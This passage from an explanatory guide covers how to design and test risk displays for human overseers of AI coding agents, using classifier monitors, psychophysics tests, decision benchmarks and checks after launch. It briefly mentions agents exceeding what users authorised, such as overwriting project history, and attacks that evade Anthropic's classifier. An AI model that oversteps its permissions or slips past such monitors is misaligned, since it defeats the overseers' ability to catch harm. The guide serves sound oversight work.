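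On its own, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. At the running example's base rate, the first stage alone would raise about 850 false alarms a day and the full system about 40. The full system would catch about 17 of the 20 harmful actions, so 29% of its alarms would be true. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

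Given this evidence, it seems right to stop asking people for routine approvals. People approve nearly everything, get worse at reviewing as the day goes on, and avoid the prompts when they can. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A system that depends on constant approval may end up with no human check.

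There are good reasons not to remove people altogether. The experiments tested tired people reading uninformative prompts. People might do much better with a well-designed alert that appeared five times a day, although nobody has shown this yet. Attackers can also search for inputs that a classifier misses. Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of the synthetic examples that the safety company Apollo Research used to attack it, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and the EU's AI Act will require human oversight for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

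The classifier's mistakes also suggest that users should confirm what they have agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, so one specific question would settle the matter. Developers seem to want such questions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

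| Case | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk below the threshold | Lets the action run | Inspects a random sample later |
| Reversible change | Lets it run and keeps a way to undo it | Reviews the changes together at the end |
| The user's intention is unclear | Holds the action | Answers one specific question |
| Amber, and the person may know something the monitor doesn't | Holds the action while the agent looks for a safer way | Reviews it in a batch, with its effects on the screen |
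| Red | Blocks the action | Investigates the agent at once |
| Irreversible change to critical systems | Holds the action whatever its score | Reviews it in full, without a queue waiting |

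## Testing a display before relying on it

A display can fail because people can't see the difference between two risks, misread the risks, or read them correctly and still decide badly. Testing for these problems in that order makes sense because the first test takes minutes and the last may take days.

### Can people tell the risks apart?

In a discrimination test, a person sees two marks, one for a risk just below the action threshold and one for a risk just above it, and says which risk is higher. A staircase procedure makes the next pair harder or easier depending on the person's answers. *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* (2020) describes how Rensink and Baldridge used this procedure to find the smallest difference in correlation that people can see between two scatterplots.

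A designer could test the 200-pixel logarithmic bar from the running example as follows. The 0.5% threshold is 85 pixels from its left end.

1. Start with an easy pair, 16 pixels apart and centred on the threshold. These marks stand for risks of 0.35% and 0.72%. Show the higher risk first or second at random, and hide the printed probabilities, because anyone can see that 0.72 is more than 0.35.
2. After two correct answers in a row, halve the gap. The next pair is 8 pixels apart (0.42% and 0.60%), and the one after that 4 pixels (0.46% and 0.55%).
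3. After any wrong answer, double the gap.
4. Count the reversals, which are the points where the gap stops shrinking and starts growing, or the other way round. After four reversals, change the gap by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.
5. Stop after 12 reversals and average the gaps at the last eight.

*PSYCHOACOUSTICS-WEB* (Grassi, Felline and colleagues, 2024) describes these settings as common in hearing research. If a person answers correctly with probability p at a given gap, the gap shrinks with probability p² and grows with probability 1 − p². The staircase settles where these probabilities are equal, at p = √0.5, or 70.7%.

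The rule for changing the gap determines the accuracy at which a staircase settles. If the gap shrinks after every correct answer and widens by the same amount after every wrong one, the staircase settles at 50% correct, which is what people score by guessing between two options (*Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, 2026). If the gap instead widens three times as much as it shrinks, the staircase settles at 75%. *Preferred auditory temporal processing regimes and auditory-motor synchronization* describes this method.

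Suppose the test gives a gap of 4 pixels. On the logarithmic bar, 0.4% and 2.5% are 40 pixels apart, so people will easily distinguish them. On a linear bar from 0 to 100%, they are 4.2 pixels apart. If people need the same 4-pixel gap on the linear bar, they will confuse the two risks in nearly three comparisons out of ten.

A short test tends to make people's eyesight look worse than it is. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, simulated thousands of staircases and found that those with few reversals overestimated the smallest gap people could see. Lapses of attention made the overestimate larger. Someone who guesses on a fifth of the trials has to be right on 76% of the others to reach the 70.7% overall at which the staircase settles, and that takes a wider gap. A few very easy pairs scattered through the session will show how often people lapse.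 In an earlier study by the same group, schoolchildren got 19% of such pairs wrong, while trained adults seldom lapse on more than 5% of trials.

### Do people read the risk correctly?

In the reading test, participants see one risk at a time and answer a question about it, such as "Of 10,000 actions like this one, how many would do harm?" The designer plots the answers against the displayed risks, both in log odds, and fits the straight line described earlier. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean accurate reading.

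Kale and colleagues chose their test values well in the fantasy-sports experiment. They used eight probabilities, four below the point where the best decision changed and four above, and spaced each set evenly in log odds. They asked for answers out of 100, which suited probabilities between 55% and 95%. The same question would not work for rare harms, because 0.4% is not a whole number out of 100.

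Suppose an overseer reads the four risks in the running example like this:

| Shown | Reported |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 0.4% | 1% |
| 2.5% | 4% |
| 52.5% | 50% |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.80 and an intercept of −0.15, which predicts that any risk above 0.16% will seem over the 0.5% threshold to this overseer. If the display doesn't mark the threshold, the overseer will probably stop the 800 actions at 0.4% as well, and lose 1,340 units a day instead of 1,180. The designer should fit a line for each person, since an average slope of 1 could come from half the team exaggerating differences and the other half ignoring them.

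Paying people for accurate answers is a good idea, but the margin for a "correct" answer has to suit the size of the risks. *Causal Support* (Kale, Wu and Hullman, 2021) asked participants to judge from charts whether a medical treatment worked, and paid a bonus whenever their probability was within 5 percentage points of the right one. Under that rule, an overseer who always answered "zero" would earn the bonus for 99.8% of the actions in the running example. A margin in log odds avoids this. It also makes sense to include a plain printed number in every test, because none of the charts in the experiment reliably beat a table of text.

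### Do people make better decisions?

The fantasy-sports experiment showed that people can read a display well and still decide badly, or read it badly and still decide well. The decision test therefore asks people to pass or stop actions, with the same mix of risks and the same consequences they would face at work. In the running example's proportions, a batch of 500 actions has 450 with a risk of 0.02%, 40 at 0.4%, nine at 2.5% and one at 52.5%.

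Designers should score each decision by its expected loss, because its actual outcome depends too much on luck. Even with perfect decisions, chance alone gives the daily loss in the running example a standard deviation of about 440 units, which is more than the difference between many displays. With this scoring, passing an action that has a 2.5% chance of being harmful always counts as the same loss, whether or not the action turns out to be harmful.

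### How much of the display's value people capture

A loss of 2,020 units a day is hard to judge on its own. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares people with an imaginary rational agent that makes perfect use of the information it has. The agent does the task twice, first knowing only the base rate and the costs, then also seeing the display. The difference between the two results is the most the display can be worth.

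In one example, a manager decides each night whether to salt a car park. The forecast low is always 5°C, but some forecasts are more certain than others, so the chance of frost is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each equally often. Salting needlessly loses 10 points, and failing to salt before a frost loses 100. Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, which loses an average of 7.96 points a night. With a display that shows the uncertainty, the best policy is to salt on the two riskier kinds of night, which loses an average of 5.69. The display can therefore save at most 2.27 points a night, while one that showed only the expected low of 5°C would save nothing.

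The same calculation works for the running example, if the overseer has no evidence apart from the score. Without the scores, the best policy is to pass everything, which costs 3,980 units a day. With them, the best policy costs 1,180, so the scores are worth at most 2,800. The share of that value that people capture is

(3,980 − observed loss) / 2,800.

| What overseers do | Daily loss | Share of value captured |
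|---|---|---|
| Stop the 200 actions above the threshold | 1,180 | 100% |
| Stop all 1,000 actions at 0.4% or more | 1,340 | 94% |
| Stop only the 20 actions at 52.5% | 1,900 | 74% |
| Stop a random 70% of the 200 | 2,020 | 70% |
| Pass everything | 3,980 | 0% |
| Stop everything | 9,980 | −214% |

Overseers who lose 2,020 units capture 70% of the value. If the share is negative, the company would do better to switch the display off and let every action run.

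Leaving out the first of the two calculations can make a display look much better than it is. In the bus experiment described earlier, people with 50-dot plots earned 97% of what the best choices would have earned. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would have earned between 90% and 96%, depending on which of three payment schemes applied. If the 97% held in each scheme, people achieved between 17% and 70% of the possible gain from using the display.

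### Finding out where the rest went

A captured share of 70% doesn't show what to fix, so Wu and colleagues split the loss by asking how well a rational agent could do with only people's answers. If the agent would do much better than the people did, the display conveyed the information but people used it badly. For example, the overseer who reads 0.4% as 1% still gives a different answer for each of the four risks, so an agent who saw only those answers could reach the full 1,180. Marking the threshold on the display would probably be enough to help this overseer.

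The method works less well when people answer only "stop" or "pass", because two very different beliefs can lead to the same answer. Asking for a probability too, at least on some trials, can reveal the difference.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the loss another way, for people who choose between an AI's recommendation and their own first judgement. Suppose the monitor recommends stopping 200 actions that the overseers would otherwise pass, and they follow a random 70% of the recommendations, stopping 140 actions. A rational agent who could also stop only 140 would stop all 20 actions at 52.5% and 120 of those at 2.5%, and would lose 1,420 units. So of the 840 units that the overseers lose unnecessarily, 240 come from following the monitor too rarely and 600 from following it on the wrong actions. Making the 20 actions at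 52.5% stand out would therefore help more than urging the overseers to trust the monitor more.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school entrance test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but nearly all of the avoidable loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

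The same calculation can show that a test isn't worth running. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, they found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational agent gained almost nothing from adding the human judgements. No display could have made the team noticeably better than the AI alone. By contrast, overseers who read the commands and know things the monitor doesn't may lose less than 1,180 units. The benchmark then has to include their first judgement, which the test should record before they see the score.

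### Why ratings can't replace the decision test

Ratings of whether people like a display, trust it or feel sure of their decisions are much easier to collect, but Wu and colleagues warn that they may have no clear relation to how well people use the information, or even an inverse one. Experiments in earlier sections support this warning. Nurses' confidence was unrelated to how well they understood a forecast, and a clearer display made people more confident in an agent's wrong answers.

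Hullman notes in *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone* that people often prefer not to see uncertainty because it is complex and abstract. If users voted on which display to adopt, they would therefore tend to favour one that omits uncertainty, even in cases where a second look would have prevented a loss.

Trust is harder to interpret, because more trust is better only when the AI is reliable. The researchers in the hotel experiment measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's verdict, and the displays that raised trust also raised accuracy. This was almost bound to happen, because the AI was nearly always a better judge than the people using it. If it had been a worse judge, the same increase in trust would have lowered accuracy.

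### When is a mistake a bias?

Suppose testers pay every participant the same $5 and tell them to "stop dangerous actions", but don't tell them that a missed harm is 199 times as bad as a needless stop. Participants who assume the two are equally bad would have a threshold of 50%, and would be right to allow actions with a 2.5% risk of harm. If most participants allow those actions, the testers might conclude that people trust AI agents too much, when the participants may only have assumed a different threshold.

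*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), which later appeared as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argues that this mistake is widespread. Its criterion is whether a rational agent who perfectly perceived everything the participants saw could have worked out the best decision. If not, participants had to guess what the researchers wanted, so a wrong guess isn't a bias.

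A study can fail this criterion even if it seems to give people plenty of information. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people use an AI that predicts delays to help them decide whether to book a flight. Participants learn that the AI is 80% accurate and see its confidence in each prediction, but they don't learn how common delays are. The confidence figure is the chance that the AI is right about flights with the same features, whether or not it predicts a delay. Participants can't work out from this how likely a flight is to be late when the AI predicts a delay, so the researchers can't fairly say that participants relied on the AI too much.

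Hullman and colleagues then checked 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions. The criterion applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment, and seven of those did so in every version.

Hullman and colleagues defend giving participants a table of losses against the objection that real overseers rarely get one. They argue that people at work have their own goals and knowledge, which they don't bring into an experiment just because its story resembles their job. Researchers who leave the losses out are partly testing whether participants happen to share their assumptions. The criterion also allows simpler comparisons. If a company assigns two displays at random and people lose less with one of them, the display caused the difference, whatever the participants knew. But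 the company can't conclude that people using the other display decided irrationally.

For a test of a risk display, the argument has consequences for three parts of the design.

Participants need to know which event counts as harmful, what they can do about it, how bad each kind of mistake is and what the score means. A score shown as a calibrated probability of harm needs no further explanation, but if the display shows a rank or a word instead, participants also need the base rate and some past cases with known outcomes. Asking them a few questions before the test will show whether they understood.

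**Incentives.** Researchers should pay participants by the same rule they use to judge them, but only seven of the 39 studies did. The rule should also make the display worth looking at. In the car-park example, participants paid $1 a night plus or minus one cent a point would earn 92.0 cents without looking at the forecast and 94.3 cents by using it perfectly, so many would reasonably ignore it. Wu and colleagues suggest subtracting a fixed amount from everybody's pay. In the running example, participants given a bonus of $10 multiplied by the share of value captured, with a minimum of zero, would earn no bonus for passing everything and $10 for perfect decisions.

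Researchers should compare people's performance with the best attainable result, since even a rational agent can't be right every time. When people report probabilities, researchers need a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score for stating what they believe. The squared error, or Brier score, is proper but suits rare harms badly. Flores and colleagues show that it averages the loss from wrong decisions evenly over all decision thresholds from 0 to 100%. The logarithmic score (log loss) averages evenly over the log odds of those thresholds, so it gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%. Reading 52.5% as 45% makes no difference to the overseer's decision, but the Brier score penalises it 13 times as heavily as reading 2.5% as 0.4%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the second mistake is more than twice the penalty for the first.

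### Faults that show up in the data

| Fault | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too many harmful cases | People stop far more cases in the test than at work, and a fixed policy does as well as perfect use of the display | Keep the real mix of risks, at least in one session |
| Feedback that overseers never get at work | Results improve steadily from trial to trial, while a group without feedback stays level | Give only the feedback the job provides, as late as the job provides it |
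| Novices in place of experts | Newcomers and experienced staff do best with different displays, or novices are still improving at the end | Include some of the people who will use the display |
| Sessions too short for fatigue | Performance is still falling when the session ends | Run at least one session as long as a shift |
| Too few people | The result changes when the researchers leave out one or two participants | Calculate the number needed in advance, or have everyone use both displays |

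The first fault can ruin a test. Suppose testers save time by making half of the actions harmful without changing the costs. The odds of harm at every score are then 499 times as high as before, so the probabilities on the screen are wrong, and even the actions marked 0.02% have a 9.1% risk. The best policy is to stop every action, so the display doesn't help overseers make better decisions in this test.

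Fatigue would have been easy to miss in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands if sessions had stopped at 20 prompts, because refusals reached their lowest rate well after that point.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between displays, a test needs roughly 16 × (SD / difference)² people per display, where SD is the standard deviation of people's losses. If the SD is 600 units a day and the company wants to detect a difference of 200, it needs about 144 people per display. Few companies have that many overseers, but having each person use both displays, in random order, reduces the number needed by removing much of the variation between people. Collecting more decisions from each person can't make up for having too few people, because a thousand decisions by five people mostly show how those five behave.

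### What to watch after launch

A test covers only the monitor, agents and staff as they were at the time. After launch, the company should keep estimating the daily loss and the share of value captured, which requires inspecting some of the actions that overseers let through. Purely random sampling is inefficient because only five of the 9,800 actions that should pass each day are harmful, so inspecting 100 a day would turn up a harmful one about every 20 days. Inspecting 100 of the 800 actions scored at 0.4% would find one every two or three days, and would also check the calibration just below the threshold, where an error matters most. The company should still inspect a small random sample of the others in case attackers find a method that the monitor scores as safe.

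Planted cases measure attention more directly. The company can occasionally show overseers dangerous commands that can't really run, as Anthropic did with its testers, and record how many they stop. A useful estimate requires a fair number of cases. If overseers stop 15 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. But if planted cases are too frequent, overseers will get used to seeing dangerous commands more often than they really occur, so it is better to pool results from the whole team over several weeks.

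If overseers record a judgement before they see the score, the company can also track how they use the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures: how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right resist wrong advice. If the first stays high while the second falls, overseers have probably begun to accept whatever the monitor recommends. Both measures can be calculated only when the true answer is known, which limits them to inspected or planted cases.

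Other warning signs don't require any inspection. Decision times that shrink towards a second or two, or a stop rate that drops during a shift, suggest that people have stopped reading. A sudden change in the number of actions above the threshold may mean that the agents, the attackers or the monitor have changed, so the company should recalibrate the scores before blaming the overseers. It should also decide before launch what result would make it act. For example, it could automatically block every action above the threshold whenever overseers stop fewer than half of the planted cases in a month.
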